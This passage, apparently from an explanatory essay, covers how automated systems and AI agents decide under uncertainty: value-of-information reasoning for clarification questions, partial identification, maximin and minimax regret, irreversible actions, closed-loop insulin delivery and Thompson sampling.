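Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending a flight and shopping from an incomplete request. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped at a set level of confidence. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal guess. In one animal example, where each question deducted 0.05 points, the method stopped after eight questions. It was only 55% confident in its answer, which was correct. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have continued to the seventeenth question. In a medical case, the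 same rule would have stopped at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis, while the method continued to the thirteenth and got it right.

Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a strong result because they had tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty per question, while the new method needed no tuning. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At 0.2 points per question, it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored about zero. An agent that valued its questions correctly would have stopped asking, so the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. The researchers also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

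An agent can sometimes learn what the user wants with less effort by acting first and letting the user correct mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes these corrections when calculating the value of asking a question. On ambiguous factual questions, its agent asked less when users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested. This reasoning suits drafting an email better than sending one, and it doesn't suit giving someone a drug, which can't be undone.

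Their second test used cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. When the researchers increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini instead of giving it the method, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve.

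Standard calculations of this kind assume the agent will make the best use of any answer. Huang and colleagues point out that a real agent may ignore an answer, or misuse it and do worse than if it had never asked. They therefore measured a question's value directly. They let an agent continue from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, several times with the question and several times without it, and took the difference in average results. They used these differences to train both the agent and a separate program that predicts when a question is worth asking.

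With a small model, Qwen3-4B, this approach had the highest average score in all ten of their settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, but in several other settings it led by about a point or less. An adapted version of Dong and colleagues' method did well in travel planning but scored 39.0% in a guessing game, where the same model scored 49.1% with no special method. Huang and Nguyen-Hien both used simulated users, and Dong and colleagues chose the penalty for asking a question instead of basing it on measurements. Real people may give vague answers, change their minds or stop replying, so how much these methods would help them is still unknown.

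### Where the calculation goes wrong

An agent may never stop asking questions if it cannot reach the level of certainty its designer requires. Suppose the designer tells the drug system to test until it is 90% sure that the drug will work. If chance alone keeps q at 0.5, no amount of testing will be enough. An agent that slightly overestimates the value of every question will also keep asking, because another question will always seem worthwhile. A designer can limit both problems by setting a maximum number of questions and deciding in advance what the system does when it reaches that number.

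Even useful questions are sometimes not worth asking. In the combined animal and diagnosis test, where the highest possible score was 20, GPT-4.1 scored 14.4 when it asked up to 20 questions per game with a penalty of 0.01 points per question. With a penalty of 0.05 points, the same questions and answers gave a score of 6.0, while the value-of-information method scored 9.1.

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For a patient who is getting worse, delay becomes more harmful over time. The naloxone implant gives the user ten seconds to respond. In the fastest cases, a little over 100 seconds then remain before severe oxygen shortage. One such question causes little delay, but ten in a row would use up nearly all the remaining time. The system should recalculate the expected harm of waiting as the patient's condition changes,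 and include the chance that nobody answers.

The opposite mistake is to stop too soon because no single test seems worthwhile. In the worked example, a test of q that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing on its own, so a system that values one test at a time would never run it. But if two independent tests of this kind are both unfavourable, the chance that q is 0.9 falls to about 16%, and treating would lose 3.3 points. This happens 29% of the time, so avoiding that loss makes the pair worth 0.95 points.

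Two tests can together change a decision that neither would change alone, as in an example based on Böttcher and Felder's figures for prostate cancer. Suppose a man has a 13% chance of cancer, and a biopsy with any treatment that follows is worthwhile only if the chance is above 26%. A positive result on the hK2 blood test alone would raise the chance to 25.7%, and a positive result on another blood test, the free-to-total PSA ratio, would alone raise it to 18.5%. If both were positive, the chance would be 34%. The doctor should run hK2 first, because only about a quarter of such men would test positive and need the second test, compared with almost two-thirds if the order were reversed. The calculation assumes that the tests make independent errors, but Böttcher and Felder warn that results may be correlated in practice.

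Checking every combination soon becomes a lot of work. Three prostate tests give 33 possible procedures, counting different orders and rules for combining the results. For this reason, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent looks only one question ahead, which they list as a limitation. If a system has only a few tests, its designer can work through the combinations beforehand and store the best procedure for each range of p, so the patient doesn't have to wait for the calculation.

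## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

The calculations about waiting and testing assumed that q was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Often nobody has grounds for assigning such probabilities. The evidence may show only that q lies somewhere in a range, and the patient with p = 0.3 should get the drug if q is at one end of that range but not if it is at the other.

### How data can leave only a range

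Suppose researchers gave the drug to 100 patients who certainly had the condition, then lost track of 80 of them. Of the 20 they could follow, 10 escaped the loss and 10 suffered it. The drug may have failed in all 80 missing patients, or worked in all of them:

Lowest possible q = 10 / 100 = 0.1

Highest possible q = (10 + 80) / 100 = 0.9

Economists call this partial identification: the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. A bigger study with the same poor follow-up would not narrow this range. With 10,000 patients and 8,000 of them missing, chance error would almost disappear, but q could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

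Researchers usually get a single figure by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, so that the missing patients did as well on average as the others. That would make q 0.5. But patients may stop answering because they got worse, or not come back because they recovered. A weaker assumption is that the success rate among the missing patients is within 20 percentage points of the 50% among the others. Then q is between 0.34 and 0.66, and treating the patient at 0.3 is worthwhile across the whole range. If the gap could be 25 points, q is between 0.30 and 0.70, and the drug might do more harm than good. The decision therefore depends on whether the limit is set at 20 points or 25, and the study cannot test either assumption. This is an example of Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", which says that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions.

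Hospital records have a worse gap, because they never contain the outcome a patient would have had under the other treatment. In the earlier example of 200 severe and mild cases, 25 of the 100 treated patients suffered the loss, as did 20 of the 100 untreated ones. If everyone had received the drug, there could have been 25 to 125 losses, depending on how the untreated patients would have responded. If nobody had received it, there could have been 20 to 120. The drug might therefore prevent up to 95 losses or cause up to 105. For a yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, a range calculated this way always includes zero effect, however many records there are.

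Combining sources can narrow the range. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records put the chance of survival under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If their patients would respond alike on average, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. This result is only as credible as that assumption, which fails if one clinician sees sicker people.

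Programs that learn from data seldom report such ranges. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, looked for published machine-learning research that did and found none. The standard practice was to fill in missing data by assuming they were missing at random. They illustrate the risk with a May 2024 opinion poll in which 54.4% of respondents favoured Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, his support could have been anything from 0.7% to 99.4%. That range is too wide to be useful, and some assumption is clearly reasonable. Still, a designer who takes a single value of q from a learned model should ask how many outcomes were missing and how the developers filled them in.

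### Discarding options, then choosing

Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, recommends two steps. The decision maker first discards any dominated option, meaning one for which another option is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Suppose an older version of the drug works equally often but has side effects worth 12 points. It would lose 9 points or gain 15, while the current drug loses 7 or gains 17, so the system can rule out the older version without knowing anything about q. The system then chooses among the remaining options by a stated criterion. None of these is best in every case, so Manski argues that a choice among them can be reasonable but not optimal.

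Sometimes the first step alone rules out many of the options. Manski describes a trial that assigned 1,292 men with high blood pressure to one of six drugs or a placebo. Some men dropped out, and others had no reading for renin, a marker that may predict which drug will work. Manski and Joel Horowitz calculated the range of possible success rates without assuming anything about the missing data. For men with a low renin response, diltiazem controlled blood pressure in at least 66% of cases, and no other treatment could have exceeded 66%. For men with a high response, they could discard two drugs and the placebo, which left four drugs. These figures ignore sampling error, and the outcome was blood pressure, not survival.

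In other problems the first step removes nothing. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) examine rules for using study results to choose between a new policy and the status quo. They prove that if some results would leave open whether the new policy helps or harms, then no rule is dominated, not even a strange one.

In the worked example, neither treating nor withholding is dominated. The gain from treating rises in a straight line with q, so only the two ends of the range matter for the worst cases:

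| Choice for patients at p = 0.3 | Gain if q is 0.1 | Gain if q is 0.9 | Worst gain | Largest regret | Average gain at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Treat | −7 | +17 | −7 | 7 | 5 |
| Treat 17 patients in 24 | −5 | +12 | −5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Withholding never does worse than 0, while treating can lose 7 points, so a system using maximin withholds the drug.

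Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best result possible in each case. If the system treats and q is 0.1, it loses 7 points that it could have kept by withholding. If it withholds and q is 0.9, it misses a gain of 17 points. The largest regret is smaller for treating, so the system treats.

A system can also assign probabilities anyway and maximise expected utility, which at even odds means treating, as before.

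The criteria sometimes agree. For the men with a high renin response, atenolol succeeded in 64% to 86% of cases and its closest alternative, clonidine, in 63% to 84%. Atenolol has both the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret, at 20 percentage points compared with 23. A designer should check whether the criteria agree before arguing about which one to use.

### Objections to the criteria

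Maximin, which Leonard Savage called "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, can rule out almost every useful action. If q were anywhere from 0.33 to 1, treating could lose a tenth of a point or gain 20, and the system would still withhold treatment. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of problems, maximin means keeping the status quo whatever a study finds.

Defenders of maximin can reply that some losses are bad enough to justify its caution. This is a good reply when a tolerable option exists. The naloxone implant has no tolerable option during an overdose, and for such a system maximin may favour acting.

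A stranger fault of minimax regret is that adding an option the system will not choose can change its decision. Constructing an example is an exercise in *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set. In the worked example, suppose a second drug becomes available that gains 20 points if the first drug's q is 0.1 and loses 30 if it is 0.9. Perhaps the second drug works only against the strain that resists the first, and harms other patients.

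| Choice | Regret if q is 0.1 | Regret if q is 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Give the first drug | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Give the second drug | 0 | 47 | 47 |

The system now withholds treatment because the second drug is available, even though it was never going to use that drug. If the hospital ran out of the second drug, the system would go back to giving the first.

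One reply is that the second drug does matter, because it raises the best result the system could have achieved if q is 0.1. That explains the change but hardly justifies it for this patient, whose prospects with the first drug are the same as before. A designer can limit the problem by fixing the list of options in advance and checking whether removing any unused option changes the decision. Dominated options don't cause this problem, since they never raise the best achievable result.

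Both criteria also depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the highest plausible q were 0.5 instead of 0.9, treating would at worst lose 7 points and at best gain 5, so a system using minimax regret would withhold. Someone has to decide which values are possible. Dominitz and Manski point out that too narrow a range leads people to discard options they should have kept, while too wide a range ignores things they know.

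The objection to assigning probabilities is that they may be arbitrary. Assuming that every value in a range is equally likely gives different results depending on how the range is described. If every value of q is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and treating gains 5 points. The same range can also be described by the number of patients with the condition whom doctors must treat to prevent one loss, which is 1 / q and runs from 1.1 to 10. If every number in that range is equally likely, the average value of q is about 0.25 and treating loses 2.6 points. Nothing in the evidence favours one description over the other. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis, which starts from assigned probabilities, can be "terrible in a practical sense" if those probabilities are inappropriate.

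The system often needs only a rough probability. If q is either 0.1 or 0.9, treating is worthwhile whenever the chance that q is 0.9 exceeds about 29% (7/24). Doctors who disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 80% can still agree to treat. If their estimates fall on both sides of 29%, picking one would hide the disagreement, and the other criteria become more attractive.

### Treating a share of patients

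A system that treats many similar patients doesn't have to treat all or none of them. Suppose it gives the drug to a randomly chosen share, s. If q is 0.1, the average regret per patient is 7 × s, from the patients it treated. If q is 0.9, it is 17 × (1 − s), from those it did not treat. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

7 × s = 17 × (1 − s)

s = 17 / 24, or about 71%

The largest regret is then about 5 points, compared with 7 for treating everyone. Among 2,400 patients, treating 1,700 can fall at most 11,900 points short of the best choice. Treating everyone can fall 16,800 points short, and treating no one, which is still the maximin choice, can fall 40,800 short. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares splitting the patients to an investor spreading money across several assets. Minimax regret always leads to such a split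 when two treatments are available and nobody knows which is better.

The split protects against a large mistake but gives up some of the average gain. At even odds, it gains 3.5 points per patient, compared with 5 for treating everyone. Someone who trusts those odds and cares only about the total should treat everyone.

Manski reports that giving the drug to a random share of patients is controversial because it treats similar patients differently. He answers that they are equal beforehand, since each has the same chance of getting the drug, though not afterwards. This answer is fair while nobody knows which group is better off, but it weakens as evidence builds up. Patients could reasonably object if the system kept the same split after the results favoured one side. Manski proposes recalculating the share for each new group of patients, using the results from earlier groups. Since chance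 decides who gets the drug, the split also works as a trial, although he justifies it by the benefit to current patients, not later ones.

An implant has only one patient. It could give the drug with a probability of 17 in 24, but the patient might find it hard to accept a decision made at random. A single clinician has the same difficulty, so Manski separates the clinician's problem, in which one patient must get one treatment, from that of a health service, which can give different treatments to different parts of a population.

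It may also be hard to specify how to randomise. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules for using trial data minimise the largest possible regret. All of these rules randomise for some results, and they can lead to different decisions from the same data. The researchers identify the one that randomises least often, because many organisations would find it difficult to randomise a policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how such a rule changes as a trial becomes less relevant to the people it will affect. If the possible mismatch is small compared with the trial's sampling error, the planner should follow the direction of the result. If the mismatch is larger, the planner should randomise, and if it is severe, the planner should ignore the trial.

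### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people dislike not knowing the probabilities, over and above their dislike of risk. Sevim and Felder represent this by first calculating the expected result for each possible probability, then giving bad results extra weight when averaging them. One simple way to do so is to square the expected losses, average the squares and take the square root. The effect depends on what is in doubt:

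| | Diagnosis in doubt: p is 0.05 or 0.30, q is 0.5 | Treatment in doubt: p is 0.3, q is 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the drug | 5 or 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss with the drug | 12.5 or 25 | 37 or 13 |
| Ordinary average, without and with the drug | 17.5 and 18.8 | 30 and 25 |
| Average with extra weight on bad results | 21.5 and 19.8 | 30 and 27.7 |

Aversion to ambiguity shifts decisions in the same directions as aversion to risk. When the diagnosis is in doubt, giving the drug narrows the spread of expected losses, so the extra weight on bad results reverses a decision to withhold it. When the treatment is in doubt, giving the drug creates the spread, so the extra weight cuts the drug's advantage from 5 points to 2.3, and a stronger aversion would remove it.

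Sevim and Felder find the same pattern when the doctor can test first. If the probability of disease is ambiguous, a doctor who dislikes ambiguity tests some patients who would otherwise go untreated, and treats without testing some who would otherwise be tested. If the ambiguity concerns treatment failure, and the test predicts failure, the effect reverses. The doctor leaves untreated some patients who would otherwise be tested, and tests some who would otherwise be treated at once. In both cases the range of patients who get a test shifts, but it may widen or narrow, so the total number of tests may rise or fall.

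Maximin is the most extreme form of this aversion. It leads to treatment when the diagnosis is in doubt, because the worst expected loss is 25 with the drug and 30 without it. It leads to withholding the drug when the treatment is in doubt. Minimax regret leads to the opposite choice in both cases. When the diagnosis is in doubt, treating could do 7.5 points of avoidable harm, while withholding could forgo only 5 points of benefit.

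With the same figures, a system using maximin can make the wrong choice if its designers measure outcomes as gains over doing nothing. On that measure, treating the patient with the doubtful diagnosis either loses 7.5 points or gains 5, while withholding treatment scores zero, so the system would withhold it. If it used the patient's total losses, it would treat. Total losses are the right measure because the worst case should include the harm from the untreated disease. Regret is the same under both measures.

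People disagree about whether a decision maker should give in to this aversion. Sevim and Felder cite an argument that public regulators should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their recommendations, because doing so reduces overall welfare, though a doctor may respect that anxiety in a particular patient. Others think it is sensible to be cautious about probabilities that are partly made up. For a machine, the patient's own attitude seems the best guide. A designer who adds aversion on the patient's behalf without asking may push the decision in a direction the patient would not want. Some people also avoid tests because they dread the results, and designers have no reason to build that into a device.

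### Matching the criterion to the system

Expected utility suits a system that makes many similar decisions and has good enough evidence to estimate rough probabilities. It also works when every plausible set of probabilities leads to the same choice. Most routine decisions about a well-studied drug are probably like this.

Maximin works better as a limit on a few actions than as a general rule. It suits a software agent that is about to delete files and cannot tell whether a backup exists, because leaving the files alone would do little harm and deleting them could be disastrous. It is a poor rule for a patient monitor when both treating and waiting might kill the patient.

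Minimax regret suits a system when both kinds of error are serious and nobody can defend a probability, such as when it must decide whether to give a new drug to patients whom no trial included. The list of options should be short and stable, because adding an option can change the result. A system that serves a whole hospital or health service could also treat only a share of patients, provided that the patients have agreed to this and someone is measuring the outcomes.

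Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory does not rank any of these criteria as more intelligent than the others, and that the choice of what to value comes before the choice of an action. So a more capable system would not settle which criterion to use by reasoning harder. People have to choose it, and they should do so before the system makes decisions about patients. Otherwise, with q between 0.1 and 0.9, someone could justify either decision after the fact, citing minimax regret for treating or maximin for withholding treatment.

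The designer should record the range for q, the evidence behind it, the options compared, the criterion, who approved it and which result would be a reason to reconsider the decision. In the study with 80 missing patients, if researchers traced 40 of them and found that the drug had worked in 30, q would lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Treating the patient at 0.3 would then be the better choice under every criterion.

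## Irreversible actions, trial steps and learning by acting

The drug system has mostly had to choose between giving the whole treatment and giving none. With many actions, a system can also stop partway, undo what it did or start with a small amount. The value of these options depends on whether the system will know more later.

### The value of being able to undo

Two papers from 1974 worked this out for public projects. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forest. Building the road destroys the forest permanently, but a planner who waits can still build it later.

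Suppose the road through the forest is worth 10 points more than a longer route around it. In a few years people will value the forest at either 0 or 18 points, with equal probability. The average is 9, so a planner who works from averages builds now and gains 1 point on average. A planner who waits will build only if the forest turns out to be worth nothing. That gains 10 points half the time, or 5 on average, so waiting is better unless the delay lowers that average by more than 4 points.

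Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result for the development of natural areas. The OECD explains that the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. Keeping the choice open has no benefit if nobody will learn anything before deciding.

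The same reasoning applies to the drug if it comes as an irreversible, long-acting injection. If q is either 0.1 or 0.9, injecting the patient at p = 0.3 now gains 5 points on average, while learning q first gains 6.5 if the delay does 2 points of harm. The same delay would gain only 3 if it taught the system nothing. Economists call the difference between 6.5 and 3, which is 3.5 points, the quasi-option value. The option value used in finance instead compares keeping the choice open with committing now, so here it is 6.5 minus 5, or 1.5. Traeger (2014) explains how the two are related in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. A designer who counted the 3.5 points in favor of waiting but forgot the harm of the delay would wait too often.

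The result is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road, and can fail when the action is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not for someone who strongly prefers benefits to stay steady over time.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the disease may permanently harm the patient while treatment is delayed, waiting can also remove options, so keeping options open is no longer a reason to prefer it. During an opioid overdose, for example, withholding naloxone to spare the patient temporary discomfort risks death from lack of oxygen.

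### Starting and stopping early

Now suppose the drug comes as an infusion. The system can start it, watch for early signs of failure, and stop after the patient has suffered only 2 points of side effects instead of 10.

| Choice for the patient at p = 0.3 | Gain if q is 0.1 | Gain if q is 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the full treatment now | −7 | +17 | 5 |
| Wait and learn q, with 2 points of harm from delay | −2 | +15 | 6.5 |
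| Start, and stop on early signs of failure | −2 | +17 | 7.5 |

Starting and stopping is at least as good as either of the others whatever the value of q, so a designer can prefer it without assigning probabilities. The only remaining alternative is withholding the drug, which a designer using maximin would still choose to avoid the possible loss of 2 points.

An option that looked worthless can become worth choosing if it can be stopped early. An older version of the drug, with 12 points of side effects, was worse than the current one in every case. But if only the older version can be stopped early, it gains 15 points or loses 2. Its average of 6.5 is better than the 5 points from committing to the current drug.

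This assumes that the early signs reveal q. If they are right only 80% of the time, the average gain falls from 7.5 to 5.1, hardly better than committing at once. Below about 79%, the system would do better to ignore them and finish the treatment. Relying on them beats waiting for certain knowledge only if they are right at least about 92% of the time.

A patient's apparent improvement may not be enough to show that a drug is working. If the probability of the condition is 0.3, seven in ten patients do not have it and may look well whatever the drug does. A laboratory result that identifies a resistant strain would be more useful. In the CAST trial, a system that stopped treatment only if the extra heartbeats continued would have kept giving drugs that suppressed the heartbeats but were killing people.

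Stopping can also cause harm. A patient may react badly to suddenly stopping some drugs, and half a course of an antibiotic may leave the hardiest bacteria alive. The designer has to include these effects in the 2 points.

### Limits on rare, severe harm

Some harms are so serious that a designer may not want the system to judge them only by their average effect. Suppose the drug causes a severe reaction in one patient in 1,000, with a loss of 2,000 points. This adds 2 points to the average harm of each dose. With q at 0.5, treating the patient at 0.3 still gains 3 points, so a system that maximises expected utility gives the drug.

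One reason to doubt that answer is that rare events are hard to measure. If nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients has the reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the average harm would be 6 points per dose, and treatment would do 1 point more harm than good. Some people also deny that small benefits to many patients can make up for a catastrophe to one.

A designer can respond with a probability limit, such as a rule that no action may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss above 1,000 points. This would rule out the drug. But the limit doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds 1,000 points, so a reaction with a 2,000-point loss counts the same as one with a 20,000-point loss.

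Averaging over the worst cases avoids that fault. The designer takes the worst 1% of possible results and calculates their average loss, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With the drug, a tenth of that worst 1% are severe reactions, and the rest are patients with the condition in whom the drug failed:

Average loss in the worst 1%, with the drug: 0.1 × 2,010 + 0.9 × 110 = 300

Average loss in the worst 1%, without the drug: 100

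If the penalty for the reaction were 20,000 points, the figure with the drug would rise to 2,100. The designer can set a maximum for this figure or give it some weight alongside the ordinary average.

Both kinds of limit can forbid an action that would prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose 2% of very ill patients die if untreated, and a drug halves those deaths but kills 0.1% of the people who take it. Among 10,000 patients, 200 die without the drug and about 110 with it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on deaths caused by the drug would forbid its use, so about 90 more patients would die.

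One reply is to count deaths from every cause under each option, including doing nothing. Withholding the drug then also breaks the limit, so the designer needs another rule for cases where every option breaks it, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk. That removes the objection, but it makes the limit similar to an ordinary comparison of deaths.

A better defence of fixed limits is that they still work when the system's estimates are wrong. The drug system with a stuck sensor would calculate a large benefit from every further dose, but a cap on the total dose would still stop it. So limits are most useful on quantities a device can measure directly, such as the amount of drug delivered, and less useful on harms it has to predict with the same faulty model.

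### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps show how a system can act well without knowing exactly what its action will do. People with diabetes use insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. The right amount changes with meals, exercise and illness, and the body takes time to respond.

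An automated system measures glucose every few minutes through a sensor under the skin, predicts where it is heading, adjusts the insulin and measures again. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes the rules of one such system, which predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop the steady background insulin |
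| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce the background insulin |
| Above 160 | Increase the background insulin |
| Above 180 | Also give 60% of the dose calculated to reach 110, at most once an hour |

The 60% rule is a trial step. Suppose the prediction is 210, and the system expects each unit of insulin to lower glucose by 50. The full correction is 2 units, so it gives 1.2. If nothing else changes, the result depends on how strongly the person actually responds:

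| Actual fall per unit | Glucose after 2 units | Glucose after 1.2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 160 | 180 |
| 50 | 110 | 150 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |

An insulin pump cannot take insulin back, so an overdose is much harder to correct than an underdose. When the system is unsure how strongly a person will respond, it can start with less than the full dose. If the person responds weakly, it can give more an hour later. If the person responds twice as strongly as expected, the smaller dose leaves glucose at a safe level, while the full dose would be life-threatening.

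The system also needs a fallback for when it loses data. If the sensor connection is lost for 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops adjusting the insulin and returns to the user's preset rates. The protocol for another trial, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, describes a similar return to preset delivery within 30 minutes. That trial's system also caps the rate of insulin and suspends delivery when glucose is at or below 77 mg/dL or falling fast. Both systems fall back to a modest, familiar dose. Stopping insulin entirely would be a poor fallback because some people with diabetes become dangerously ill within hours without it.

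Randomised trials support the approach. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 319 adults to automated delivery or their usual way of taking insulin. Both groups wore glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, had fallen from 8.2% to 7.3% with automation and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 0.8). Time in the target range rose from 48% to 64% of the day with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. Low glucose was uncommon in both groups, though one person using automation had a severe episode.

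The manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes Care, paid for the trial. Its 13 weeks were too short to show whether people had fewer heart attacks or less kidney disease. Glucose is a surrogate for those outcomes, though a much better-tested one than extra heartbeats were. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people and found a larger gain in time at normal glucose levels, of 22 percentage points.

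Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, tested an older Medtronic system for six months in 252 people. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer. In people who started with fairly good control, automation cut the time spent with low glucose by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day, compared with injections. The automatic mode was active for 78% of the time in people with poorer control and 85% in the others. The measured benefit therefore includes many hours when the pump had left automatic mode, as it would in ordinary use. The commentators cited in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) expect users to need to be attentive and have some problem-solving skill.

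US regulators have set out how manufacturers should build such devices. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers any device that measures a patient's body and adjusts treatment automatically, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It isn't binding, and it recommends that manufacturers:

- define what the device must know about the patient before automatic treatment starts, and what it tells the user when that treatment ends;
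- limit the dose, how fast it changes and the total delivered, including any part the body has not yet responded to;
- design a fallback mode for faults, allowing for the time a user needs to react;
- record every change of mode and every intervention by a clinician.

It also recommends that the device warn the user if it has been delivering the maximum treatment for longer than expected without reaching its target, since the treatment may be failing. The device should also display how much treatment it is giving. It can hold blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the pressure looks normal while the patient gets worse.

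Feedback of this kind depends on quick, reliable measurements and on doses small enough that a mistake is survivable. A defibrillator, for example, can't deliver a tenth of a shock first to see how the patient responds.

### Learning across many patients

When one patient's response comes too late or provides too little information, a system can still learn from many patients. The simplest way is to give the drug to a randomly chosen group and compare their results with those of the other patients. This sacrifices the least expected benefit near the action threshold, where giving the drug and withholding it have about the same expected value.

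With an average q of 0.5, treating a patient at p = 0.18 loses 1 point and treating one at p = 0.22 gains 1. Suppose the system tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each of 1,000 patients spread evenly between those two values. It loses an average of about 0.25 points per patient, or 250 in total. If q is 0.9, about 100 of the 500 untreated patients and 10 of the 500 treated ones suffer the loss. If q is 0.1, the figures are about 100 and 90. This difference is large enough to show which value of q is correct. Knowing q gains the system an average of 3.5 points for each later patient at p = 0.3, so it recovers the 250 points after 72 such patients.

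Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, shifts patients towards the better treatment while the evidence is still coming in. Suppose a system must choose between drugs A and B for patients who certainly have the condition, and can soon tell whether the drug worked. After s successes and f failures with a drug, the plausibility of each possible success rate x is proportional to:

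x^s × (1 − x)^f

For each new patient, the system draws one success rate at random for each drug, with more plausible rates more likely to come up. It then gives the drug with the higher draw and updates that drug's record. A run might begin like this:

| Patient | Chance of getting A | Draw for A | Draw for B | Drug given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.35 | A | Worked |
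| 2 | 67% | 0.71 | 0.80 | B | Failed |
| 3 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.40 | A | Worked |
| 4 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.22 | A | Failed |
| 5 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 | B | Worked |
| 6 | 63% | | | | |

Drug A has worked in two patients out of three and B in one out of two, so Thompson sampling is only slightly more likely to give the sixth patient A. If A had worked in 60 of 100 patients and B in 40 of 100, it would give A to more than 99% of new patients. If those were the true success rates, a trial that kept assigning half of its patients to each drug would have about 100 fewer successes among 1,000 patients than if everyone got A. Thompson sampling usually loses far fewer successes.

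The method can mistake a change in the patients for a difference between the drugs, which equal allocation avoids. Suppose the drugs are equally good, but patients who come later are less ill. Of the first 100 patients, 50 get each drug and 40% recover. By chance A pulls ahead, so of the next 100 patients, 80 get A and 20 get B, and 70% recover. Now 58% of the patients on A and 49% of those on B have recovered, so the system will favour A even more. Comparing patients only with others treated in the same period corrects this. The method also learns slowly if the outcome takes months to appear, and a designer who uses a quick surrogate instead risks repeating the mistake of CAST faster.

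A trial can also involve just one patient. The patient takes the drug and a placebo in random order, perhaps for a week each, and the system compares the two weeks. If the drug has no effect, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that it will do better than the placebo in all of five such pairs. This kind of trial comes closest to showing what the drug does for a particular person, but it works only for a lasting, stable condition and a drug whose effects appear and fade quickly, so it can't test emergency treatments or cures.

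### Is it right to act partly to learn?

The patients who lose the 250 points in the coin-tossing example may never benefit from the results. A doctor is supposed to do what seems best for each patient, but a patient at 0.22 who gets no drug because of a coin toss loses an expected 1 point so that others may gain.

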